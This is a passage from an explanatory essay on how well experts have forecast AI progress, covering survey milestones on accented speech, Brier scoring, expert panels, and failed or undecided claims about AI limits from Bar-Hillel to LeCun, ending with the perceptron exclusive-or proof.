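The next survey followed in October 2023, after ChatGPT and a year of rapid progress. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compared the fixed-probabilities answers from 2022 and 2023, trimming the extremes. The 2023 respondents expected the accent milestone about 2.7 years sooner than the 2022 respondents had, with a margin of error from about one year to more than four. The average shift across all 32 milestones was one year, so the accent forecast moved more than average. Even so, of the 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues could compare with the first survey,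 15 had later forecast dates in 2023 than in 2016.

The latest round ran in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the number of analysed responses as 1,580. Respondents saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 in the survey a year earlier and 2061 in the 2016 survey. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2098. Because occupations consist of tasks, this 56-year gap is a reason for caution about any single date from these surveys. The accent milestone is much more concrete, so the answers to it should be somewhat steadier.

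### Did anyone meet the milestone?

In February 2023 Patrick Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, judged which of the 32 milestones had happened, a step called resolution. He counted the accents milestone as met, based on OpenAI's comparison of Whisper with professional transcribers, in which the two performed almost equally well. Since the milestone requires only the performance of a typical human, and professionals are presumably better, he thought Whisper very probably passed.

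The writer Scott Alexander, who was scoring the same survey, at first planned to mark the milestone as unmet. He cited Beaver's article on human parity and thought the machine had to match the best transcribers. When Levermore pointed out the actual wording, Alexander said he had misremembered it and accepted the verdict. But *Through a Glass Darkly*, the article he then published, dates the achievement to 2022 in its first table and marks it as not yet achieved in the next two, which cover the 2022 survey and the change between surveys. The article has the same inconsistency for a milestone about making new video from a different camera angle.

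Levermore's argument has a gap. The recordings in OpenAI's comparison were varied, but the milestone specifies both accents and noise. Professionals may be better than typical people at transcribing clear speech, but that doesn't show how well the machine handles a noisy room full of different accents. One reader of Levermore's analysis tried Whisper on such a recording and thought it did slightly worse than a typical person would.

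The phrase "typical human" is also ambiguous about which listeners to use. A typical listener in Delhi would surely have done better with Indian speakers than the mostly US-based crowd workers in the Deep Speech 2 test, so a recogniser could pass against one group and fail against the other.

The milestone remains unproven because there is no good recent comparison of speech recognition systems with ordinary listeners. But the survey question was about feasibility, and a well-funded laboratory that spent a year collecting accented, noisy speech would have a good chance of matching a listener with no special experience of the accents. The milestone is probably met under the survey's wording, and Levermore's decision looks more defensible now than in early 2023.

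### What the Brier score says

Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, and one who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

He looked at what respondents had expected within five and a half years. For accents, the middle answers were a 10% chance after five years, 50% after ten and 90% after twenty. He rounded down to the last of these figures, which gave 10%. Since he counted the milestone as met, its score was

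(0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

Had he counted it as unmet, the score would have been (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01.

He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened. His rounded forecasts had given one of these a 90% chance, three a 50% chance and six a 10% chance. Among the 22 that hadn't happened, four had a 50% chance and 18 had a 10% chance. The whole calculation fits on one line:

Brier score = (1 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.25 + 18 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

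That is only slightly better than 0.25. Levermore also tested how the score would change if respondents had been more or less optimistic overall. Lengthening every forecast timeline by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening every timeline by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. Randomly shuffling the dates among the milestones gave a score of 0.31. He concluded that the experts had done fairly well at predicting both the general speed of progress and which areas would move fastest.

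The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the second. By Levermore's estimate, the experts expected about nine milestones to happen, close to the ten he counted. But someone who knew only this total and gave each of the 32 milestones the same chance, 9 in 32 or 28%, would have scored about 0.22, almost as good as the experts. The experts' views on particular tasks therefore added very little to their sense of the overall pace. Rounding probably made their score somewhat worse, since some of the forecasts that Levermore treated as 10% implied a higher chance by then.

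With so few milestones, a single verdict can change the score considerably. If the accent milestone were judged unmet, the experts' score would improve from 0.21 to 0.19. If Levermore had counted high-school history essays as met, which he considered doing after Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, the score would have worsened to 0.24. Both decisions are arguable, and together they can move the score from respectable to only slightly better than a coin toss.

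The forecasters had thought early success with accents unlikely, so calling the milestone unmet would make their forecast look better, even though it sounds like the sceptical position. Levermore instead judged the milestone met, which makes the forecasters too pessimistic by about three and a half years if Whisper met it in 2022 and their date was 2026.

### Forecasting the past

Alexander scored the 2016 survey differently, comparing the year each milestone happened with the median forecast. The forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six. The only result outside the range respondents were 90% sure of was for the video game Angry Birds, which they had wrongly expected computers to master by then. Alexander was impressed by the forecasts until he looked at the 2022 survey.

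Grace's team had kept the old questions, including those about things AI systems could already do. The poker program Pluribus had beaten top players in 2019, and Alexander's judges agreed that it played well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents expected AI to reach that milestone in 2027. According to Alexander's table, systems could also sort images of unfamiliar objects into groups and write simple Python code by 2021, but the respondents predicted 2025 for both.

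Perhaps respondents assumed that a question about the future couldn't refer to something already done. Alexander could check this explanation against five more milestones, which his judges ruled that ChatGPT met when it came out about three months after the survey closed. These were still unmet in the summer of 2022, so nobody could have dismissed them as trick questions. The respondents had expected them to take five, four, five, ten and nine years.

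Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived sooner than the 2022 respondents expected and none that arrived later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. The order in which people expected AI to accomplish the tasks was also almost unrelated to the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

The count of nine to nil exaggerates the bias towards pessimism, because Alexander scored the 2022 survey within about a year, when only early surprises could show up. In 2023, nobody could yet know whether a forecast of 2027 was too early. The early scoring doesn't excuse the respondents who gave future dates for things that had already happened.

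Alexander's explanation resembles Moore's. People may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give much the same number whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had only repeated their old waiting times. A forecast of six years is nearly right if made seven years before a milestone, but far too long if made just before it. If this explanation is correct, the success of the 2016 forecasts was partly luck.

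A simpler explanation for some of the wrong forecasts is that researchers specialise, and somebody who works on robot arms may not know what the best poker program or speech recogniser can do. This can't explain all of them, because the ASRU polls asked speech specialists about speech, and the specialists were wrong too.

Alexander also looked at Metaculus, a website where people compete to forecast events and build a track record. The site's combined forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions did much better than a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. On the 56 questions about AI, the advantage over the formula was about 30% smaller. Practice at forecasting seems to help with AI, but less than it does with other subjects, although the AI questions may just have been harder.

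### Newer evidence from expert panels

One-off surveys can't easily show whether people keep predicting that a milestone is the same number of years away, because most respondents are new each time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has set up a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

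This agrees with the 2022 survey and concerns much more recent systems. But a benchmark can be very different from the job people care about. Speech recognisers, for example, beat professional transcribers on telephone calls years before they handled accents well. An expert who underestimates next year's test scores could still be right about when a system will be dependable in a hospital or a call centre.

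The median also hides wide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 LEAP question on whether AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. At least one of these groups must be badly wrong about the odds. The review also warns that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their field. The ASRU respondents of 2009 are a counterexample, since they expressed little optimism despite having professional reasons for it.

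Readers can also misunderstand what a panel has forecast. According to a commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported a 23% chance of a rapid-progress scenario by 2030, then corrected this. The average expert had forecast that 23% of the panel would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. Asking the question this way avoids a dispute like the one over accents, because the panel's own vote determines the answer. But the forecast is then about other experts' opinions, which may be wrong.

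Short-term results have not yet shown whose long-term view to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better on questions about 2025, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People can agree about next year's systems and still disagree by decades about when AI will reach human level.

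### Awni Hannun's forecasts for 2030

In August 2021, the speech researcher Awni Hannun published *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, which gives a date for his forecasts and the reasoning behind them, whereas polls record only a date. He wrote that many of the forecasts would surely prove wrong and that some were closer to a wish list. The forecasts are for 2030, so any score in October 2026 is provisional.

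His technical forecasts have been fairly accurate so far. He expected networks that first learn from unlabelled data to become as common in speech recognition as they already were in work on text. Wav2vec 2.0 had already shown that this method could work for speech. Whisper was later trained without this step, but many of the recognisers of 2025 and 2026 contain large language models, which learned from enormous amounts of unlabelled text. So the forecast looks right, though partly in a way he didn't describe.

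He also predicted that recognisers would stop passing a single transcript to the programs that use their output. He favoured passing a network of possible wordings, each with a probability, so that the receiving program could use its own information to choose between "pen" and "pin". In a recogniser built around a large language model, that model chooses the wording itself, which serves the same purpose in a different way.

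Hannun also forecast that researchers would stop publishing papers whose main news was a lower word error rate on a standard benchmark. They haven't stopped yet. Developers still advertise such scores, and the accent tests of 2026 still measure word error rate. But his complaint was that the old benchmarks had become too easy, and several groups have since built the harder ones he said were needed.

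Some of his forecasts are difficult to check. He expected software to do 99% of transcription work by 2030, with people correcting the output and handling the hardest passages. Checking that would require a count of all paid transcription. He also expected most recognition to run on the user's own device, and testing that would take usage figures. His forecast about voice-controlled augmented-reality glasses has a clear date, but he doesn't say how many people, beyond a few enthusiasts, would have to wear them to refute it.

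Of his forecasts, the one about personalisation is the most relevant to accents. He expected recognisers to adapt deeply to each user by 2030, and expected this to help most with speech that is rare in the training data. He cited an experiment in which personalised models cut errors by 64% for people with speech disorders. The accent tests of 2025 and 2026 show no sign of this change, but they mostly compare general models that treat every speaker alike, and would not detect adaptation that happens on a person's own phone.

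Hannun supported this forecast by claiming that, for short utterances out of context, recognisers had reached or would soon reach the lowest error rate that the sound allows. That may be nearly true for clear American speech, but it can't be true of most systems for most accents. Recognisers tested on the same accented recordings still get very different scores, and only the best of them could be at the limit.

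Hannun's least successful forecast so far is that voice assistants would make only incremental progress in understanding language by 2030, including in keeping up a conversation and answering questions on a wide range of subjects. ChatGPT appeared little more than a year after he wrote this, and Alexander's judges credited it with several question-answering abilities at once, which is more than incremental progress. Assistants on phones and speakers have their own problems, though, and Hannun's prediction that nobody would fully solve language understanding by 2030 may still be correct.

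He had called these problems "AI-complete", meaning that a machine able to solve them would have general intelligence. Pierce had said something very similar about the phonetic typewriter in 1969. Neither claim gives a date, so each becomes a forecast only when someone adds that general intelligence is a long way off, or that nothing short of it will do much good. Hannun's forecast depended on such an addition.

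## Other abilities that AI was said to be unable to acquire

About sixty years before Hannun called language understanding "AI-complete", the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a similar argument about machine translation. He had organised the field's first conference in 1952, when he estimated that he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on it. By 1960 he had decided that its main goal was an illusion. He based his case on the sentence "The box was in the pen", arguing that a program could not tell that "pen" meant an enclosure without knowing the relative sizes of boxes and pens.

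### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) told a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel considered only two meanings of "pen", a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Every reader picks the enclosure, but he claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

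Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field of machine translation, thought a machine could work out what a word means by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already knows something about the world. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but "pen" means a writing tool in the first and an enclosure in the second. A program that only checks which words are nearby will translate "pen" the same way in both. People get it right because they know roughly how big pens and inkstands are.

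When he put this to colleagues, they suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would require a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". No list could hold everything people know, because they infer so much of it. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, without having memorised either fact.

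Bar-Hillel was right that readers rely on knowledge of this kind. His word "imaginable" is harder to defend, because in the same passage he granted that one could imagine a machine making such inferences. He objected only that nobody had seriously proposed how to build one.

His "never" also varied in strength. Bar-Hillel (1953) had ruled out accurate automatic translation only for the near future, and had said it would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that learn, or some combination of the two. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the long survey that includes the 1960 demonstration as an appendix, calls the goal unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", but the appendix rules it out only for the foreseeable future. The survey also left open the possibility that machines that learn could do it, since he wrote that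 machines without that ability would never translate well consistently. Two years later, in *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962), he mostly dismissed that possibility. He called speculation about learning machines premature at best, and said it seemed certain to him and a growing minority that machine quality "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

Bar-Hillel's 1953 version has held up best because he named the right conditions, though he later stopped believing that anyone would meet them. Language models have since met them. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, and it learns those numbers.

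He consistently applied a clear standard, that the machine had to match an average qualified translator without a human editor. He accepted that such translators make mistakes. Masterman (1959), who ran a language research group in Cambridge, answered the "pen" sentence by defending a lower goal, translation that was "reasonably idiomatic".

Bar-Hillel also explained why early progress had misled people. Suppose a program has settled 16 words of a 20-word Russian sentence, and the other four have three possible translations each. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 versions of the sentence, down from tens of thousands. The four remaining words are the hard ones, even though the work looks nearly finished. He expected them to take many times the effort already spent, and he thought a few percent would stay out of reach for good.

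### What the ALPAC committee concluded

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which Pierce chaired, reached a narrower verdict. ALPAC (1966) reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect". The members thought sudden success very unlikely but wrote that nobody could rule it out. They also printed a letter from Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that automatic translation would be feasible some day.

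They had good evidence about the systems of the time. People who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The report reprints four programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. The one used by the US Air Force wrote "cages of different fabrics" where another had "cells of the different tissues". The Air Force program had chosen the wrong meaning for both nouns, the mistake Bar-Hillel had described.

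ALPAC recommended continuing the research for its scientific value, not because it expected better practical translation soon. But according to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, people outside the field took the report to mean that machine translation was hopeless, and the research lost US funding for some twenty years.

Bar-Hillel and the committee were right in practice for decades, because anyone who needed a reliable translation had to pay a person. That has changed. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's annual test for 2025, which compared 60 systems on texts deliberately chosen to be harder. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that large language models outperformed dedicated translation engines such as Google Translate and DeepL on every task.

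Nobody can reasonably claim that machines will never come close to a qualified translator, but it is less certain whether they have matched one. Tom Kocmi, who helps run the annual test, told Slator that claims of machines matching humans are unreliable, partly because human evaluation needs better design.

Farrell, writing for translators, asked three systems to translate Bar-Hillel's "pen" sentence into Italian. GPT-4 chose *penna*, the writing tool, while Google Translate and DeepL chose *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen. Farrell doesn't credit those two engines with a sense of size, and he points out that the sentence is ambiguous for people too, since John might live on a farm. That ambiguity doesn't weaken Bar-Hillel's argument much, because a toy box fits in a sheep pen or a playpen but not in a writing pen. The bigger problem is that a single translation of one sentence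 by each system is very little evidence of what the systems know.

The universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel called chimerical looks more feasible now. The blog The Universe of Discourse (2026) contrasts Doug Lenat, who spent forty years trying to write down common knowledge for a computer by hand, with the language model Claude, which has absorbed such an encyclopedia from text. Bar-Hillel's conclusion depended on nobody finding an easy way to give a computer that knowledge.

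Bar-Hillel warned against programs that always produced smooth text but were right only 95% of the time, because the reader would have no sign of which sentences were wrong. Speech recognisers built on large language models have the same fault.

### Dreyfus on chess

Hubert Dreyfus, whose warning about climbing trees Levinson borrowed, was also the best-known critic of computer chess. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he wrote that no existing program played even amateur chess and that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one of the most celebrated programs. In a popular retelling, an MIT professor of the 1960s claims that no computer program could defeat even a ten-year-old, which turns Dreyfus's description of the programs of the day into a claim about all programs.

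Dreyfus was partly to blame for such readings, because he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" without qualification. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that elsewhere in the report Dreyfus makes clear that he meant a digital computer programmed with the techniques of that time, which used explicit symbols and rules. Muehlhauser had expected a poor argument but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers who replied to Dreyfus often misreported him.

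The argument about chess was that good players first see that some part of the board matters, and only then count through possible moves there. For a program that can only count through moves, the number of sequences to examine grows exponentially. With 30 possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 sequences, and each further turn multiplies that by 30.

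The program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Muehlhauser's reading supports much of what Dreyfus wrote about AI in general, but not what he wrote about chess. Deep Blue was a digital computer that searched enormous numbers of positions and scored them with rules its builders had mostly written, which is the approach Dreyfus's argument suggested would fail. Dreyfus could fairly reply that it didn't play as people do. But he had set no clear standard for future programs, so it is hard to tell whether he was predicting that they would play badly or only that they would play differently from people.

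Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had similar doubts but was careful to limit them to existing computers. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser reprints, he suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components would work together and no single component would have a job that anyone could easily describe. This description fits neural networks fairly well.

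### A left turn across traffic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which jobs computers would take over. They gave driving as one example of work that would probably stay with people. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to consider so many things that Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the driver's behaviour.

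People who doubted that computers could drive thought of them as machines that follow rules. A programmer can automate a calculation because somebody can spell out the steps, but drivers can't spell out what they do at a junction. In 2004, computers seemed very far from matching ordinary human driving in ordinary traffic. That March, DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert, with no traffic, and the best entrant covered about seven miles.

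Five driverless vehicles finished DARPA's desert race in 2005. Google announced in 2010 that its cars had been driving themselves on public roads, with people on board to take over. In 2020 its sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. These taxis can turn left across traffic, but they keep to areas the company has prepared and can get advice from staff when they are stuck, so they don't yet match a person who can drive a rented car in an unfamiliar country.

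Levy and Murnane may still be right about the rules of driving, since nobody has written a full list of them. Engineers instead trained much of the driving system on recordings, as speech researchers did when they stopped listing pronunciations. The mistake was to assume that a machine can't acquire a skill until someone can explain its rules.

### LeCun's moved table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that a machine trained only on text would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He argued that no text in the world explains this, because everybody knows it, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it.

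The claim covers only one method, training on text, but it rules out success however much that method improves. It is also easy to test. Little more than a year later, people were asking GPT-4 the question and getting the right answer.

This is limited evidence, for two reasons. Once the podcast was online, a model could have learned the answer to LeCun's example from the podcast itself. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on images as well as words, so it wasn't strictly the text-only kind of model he meant. New variations are a better test, such as asking what happens to a marble on a tilted tray or a cup on a tablecloth that somebody pulls away quickly. Language models now usually answer questions like these correctly, which memorizing one podcast could hardly explain.

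LeCun was probably right that few people had written the rule down, but text can convey information without stating it. Stories mention lamps that fall when somebody bumps the desk, and drinks that spill when a waiter tilts the tray. A model predicting the next word in millions of such passages does better if it learns something that works like the rule. Bar-Hillel had made the same point about people and their eight chairs, though he took it as a reason machines would fail.

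Answering questions in words is also a narrow test of physical knowledge. A model that correctly predicts what happens to the cup might be useless for controlling a robot arm that has to catch it.

### Planning with blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, has tested whether language models can plan. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues argued that language models that write one word at a time "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They proposed using the models to suggest plans and a separate program to check them.

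The reason is that a model does about the same amount of computation for each word, however difficult the problem is. Finding a plan can require trying many sequences of actions and backing out of dead ends, and larger problems take more work. Kambhampati and his colleagues concluded that the models were recalling plans similar to ones in their training data.

Their main test uses toy blocks. The model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacks into another, and a program checks whether the list works. In a disguised version, the researchers replace the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words but keep the logic the same. The new names make no difference to a conventional planning program. The researchers report that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid, and that even fewer were valid when the problems were disguised.

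In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati tested it within weeks, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, where earlier models had solved hardly any. On problems that needed at least 20 moves, it solved about 24%. A conventional planner solved every problem in a fraction of a second.

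A year later Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp published *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard problems from a planning competition as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the problems still lowered GPT-5's performance, though by less than it had for earlier models.

So the claim held for the models it was based on, and the explanation helps explain why later ones did better. A reasoning model still does a fixed amount of work per word, but it can write thousands of words before it answers, which lets it search for a solution. Kambhampati's group treats such systems as a new category, "large reasoning models", and OpenAI did train o1 differently. But o1 also produces one word after another, so if the 2024 paper's claim is read as covering all models that work this way, it has failed,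 at least on standard problems.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Some would take a specialist days to solve. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2%. Epoch showed some of the hardest problems to prominent mathematicians, including Terence Tao, who expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". He pointed out that many of them had almost no relevant training data.

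This was a forecast about timing, and nobody said that machines would never solve the problems, but it still went wrong quickly. A month later, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the set. Epoch then added Tier 4, a group of problems meant to be harder than the ones Tao had seen, on which the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, 22 months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4 and then solved the last problem there that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!*

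The scores call for some caution. OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and had access to most of its problems. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some earlier results had been graded against wrong answers. The test also checks only final answers, so a system can get credit without a sound proof. Even allowing for these problems, the score is still far above the 2% of 2024.

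Tao knew better than almost anyone how hard the problems were for people. But the forecast also depended on how fast AI would improve and on whether a system needs many examples of a kind of problem before it can solve one, and mathematical expertise helps much less with those questions.

### Claims that no test has settled

The claim Fortner quoted, that "computers cannot understand language", comes from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores's book *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). Winograd knew the field well, having built one of the most admired language programs of the early 1970s, which could discuss and move blocks in a simulated world. He and Flores argued that understanding what someone says means taking on commitments. If you agree to be somewhere at noon, you owe it to the other person to appear, and they can blame you if you don't. In their view, a computer can't take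 on such an obligation, even if it prints "I'll be there".

A better language model doesn't refute this argument, because the argument makes understanding depend on commitment rather than on the quality of answers. People disagree about whether understanding requires commitment, since a child who overhears a conversation seems to understand it without promising anything. They also disagree about whether a machine could ever take on obligations, which depends on law and custom as much as on engineering.

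People easily mistake claims of this kind for failed forecasts. Mortimer Taube, a librarian and pioneer of information retrieval, wrote in 1960 that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". In context, he was talking about what playing is like for a person, including seeing at a glance that a line on the board is empty. He accepted that a machine could calculate the same fact, so neither Deep Blue's wins nor any other chess result could refute his claim. His idea of playing is still questionable, since blind people play chess.

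LeCun's current position is harder to classify. In September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs Will Not Lead to Human Intelligence*. He thinks a system needs an internal model of how the physical world behaves, learned largely from video and other sensory data, and that predicting words won't produce one. He left Meta to found a company that works on his alternative, so he has money as well as reputation at stake.

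LeCun's example of the table is a reason to be careful with this argument, because the example relied on the same premise about what text leaves out and turned out to be wrong. That doesn't refute the wider claim, since human-level intelligence covers far more than answering questions. There is also no agreed test for human-level intelligence, and reaching it may not settle the dispute. If the system that got there combined a language model with a network trained on video and a separate memory, LeCun could point to the added parts and his opponents to the language model at its center.

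### Who moved the standard?

Defenders of AI often complain that once a machine can do something, critics decide that it never took intelligence. Chess is the usual example, and Douglas Hofstadter's change of view is a documented case. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He speculated that any program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. When Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter said he used to think that chess required thought, and "Now, I realize it doesn't."

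Hofstadter did change his standard, but he said so, and he had a reason. If a program can beat Kasparov and do nothing else, then chess is poor evidence of general intelligence, and it would be foolish to keep using it as a test. But changing the standard afterwards couldn't make his original prediction correct. He was wrong in 1979 about what strong chess would take. Any new claim, such as that music needs a soul, dates from when he made it and needs its own evidence.

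The complaint doesn't fit every critic. In both 1960 and 1962, Bar-Hillel asked for the quality of an average qualified translator, while Masterman, who defended machine translation, proposed a lower standard. That wasn't dishonest, because a rough translation is useful. But anyone comparing old predictions with new systems has to check whether the standard has been raised or lowered.

Critics object that systems pass tests without having the ability the tests are meant to measure. Bar-Hillel anticipated this objection. He admitted that a programmer could get the "pen" sentence right with an arbitrary rule, but said that the rule would fail on the next example. A system that always translates "pen" in the phrase "in the pen" as an enclosure will pass his test, but it will make the same choice in "The ink was in the pen", where "pen" means a writing instrument.

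One way to test the charge is to change details that shouldn't matter and see whether the system still succeeds. Another is to change details that should matter and see whether its answer changes. The disguised block problems are a test of the first kind. o1-preview's score fell from 97.8% to 52.8% when the problems were disguised, so much of its skill depended on familiar words. Some of it didn't, since the model still solved more than half of the disguised problems. People would probably do worse on the disguised version too, so a drop alone doesn't prove that the ability is missing.

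A critic who makes this charge should be able to name a task that the system will fail because it lacks the ability. If the system passes that one too, the charge gets weaker. If no result would count against the charge, the critic is making a claim like Winograd and Flores's about what understanding is, which doesn't predict what the machine will be able to do. For many practical purposes the distinction doesn't matter, since a passenger in a driverless taxi needs it to turn left safely whether or not it understands traffic.

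The table below scores each claim by its original wording. Where the wording changed or had two parts, the last column gives the split.

| Verdict | Claim | Why |
|---|---|---|
| False | LeCun, 2022: a text-trained model will never learn that an object moves with its table | Models answer the question and variations on it, though many have also trained on images |
| False | Tao, 2024: FrontierMath's hardest problems will resist AI for several years at least | A model had nearly full marks on a harder set within two years |
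| False | Dreyfus, 1965, read as a limit on chess programs | Deep Blue won by search and written rules; his description of the programs of 1965 was accurate |
| True only of the method | Levy and Murnane, 2004: hard to imagine finding the rules for a left turn in traffic | Engineers trained systems on data instead of writing out all the rules |
| True only of the method | Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024: language models can't plan by themselves | It held for models that answer at once; reasoning models plan well on standard problems and less well on disguised ones |
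| Right for a long time | Bar-Hillel, 1960: no automatic translation of human quality in the foreseeable future | It held for decades; his "never approach" of 1962 has failed, and full equality is unproven |
| Right for a long time | ALPAC, 1966: no useful unedited translation of scientific text in immediate prospect | The members gave no date and didn't rule out later success |
| Undecided | Winograd and Flores, 1986: computers cannot understand language | It depends on what understanding is, and test scores don't bear on that |
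| Undecided | LeCun, 2026: language models are no path to human-level intelligence | Nobody has built such a system by any path, and there is no agreed test |

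## What mathematical proofs of AI's limits do and do not rule out

Many of the failed claims about what AI could do rested on someone's judgement of how hard a task was. A mathematical proof that no machine of a certain kind can do a task is stronger evidence, because it covers every machine of that kind, including those not yet built.

To prove a limit on AI, a mathematician has to define the machine, the task and success exactly, and the theorem applies only where those definitions hold. People overstate the theorem when they repeat its conclusion without the definitions, turning "no machine of this kind can do this perfectly" into "AI can't do this".

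### Exclusive-or

The best-known example concerns the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) worked out mathematically what such machines could compute. A perceptron runs many small tests on its input, multiplies each result by a weight and adds up the products. It answers yes if the total is above a threshold, and it learns by adjusting the weights.

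In the simplest case there are two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and the tests just read them. The unit outputs 1 when ax + by > t, where a and b are the weights and t is the threshold. Exclusive-or is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. To compute it, the unit would have to meet four conditions:

- For inputs 0 and 0 the output must be 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- For inputs 1 and 0 the output must be 1, so a > t.
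- For inputs 0 and 1 the output must be 1, so b > t.
- For inputs 1 and 1 the output must be 0, so a + b ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b > 2t. By the first condition t isn't negative, so 2t is at least t, and a + b > t. That contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights work and training can't find any.

One more unit is enough to solve the problem. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, give a network with a "hidden" unit h between the inputs and the output:

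h = 1 if x + y > 1.5, otherwise 0

output = 1 if x + y − 2h > 0.5, otherwise 0

| x | y | h | x + y − 2h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and then it cancels them.

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert asked how much of a picture a perceptron's tests would need to see. They allowed each test to look at several inputs at once, so exclusive-or, often described as the book's main result, is easy with a test that looks at both x and y. One of their theorems is about parity, which means deciding whether the number of black squares in a picture is odd. Parity extends exclusive-or to many inputs, and it requires at least one test that looks at every square.

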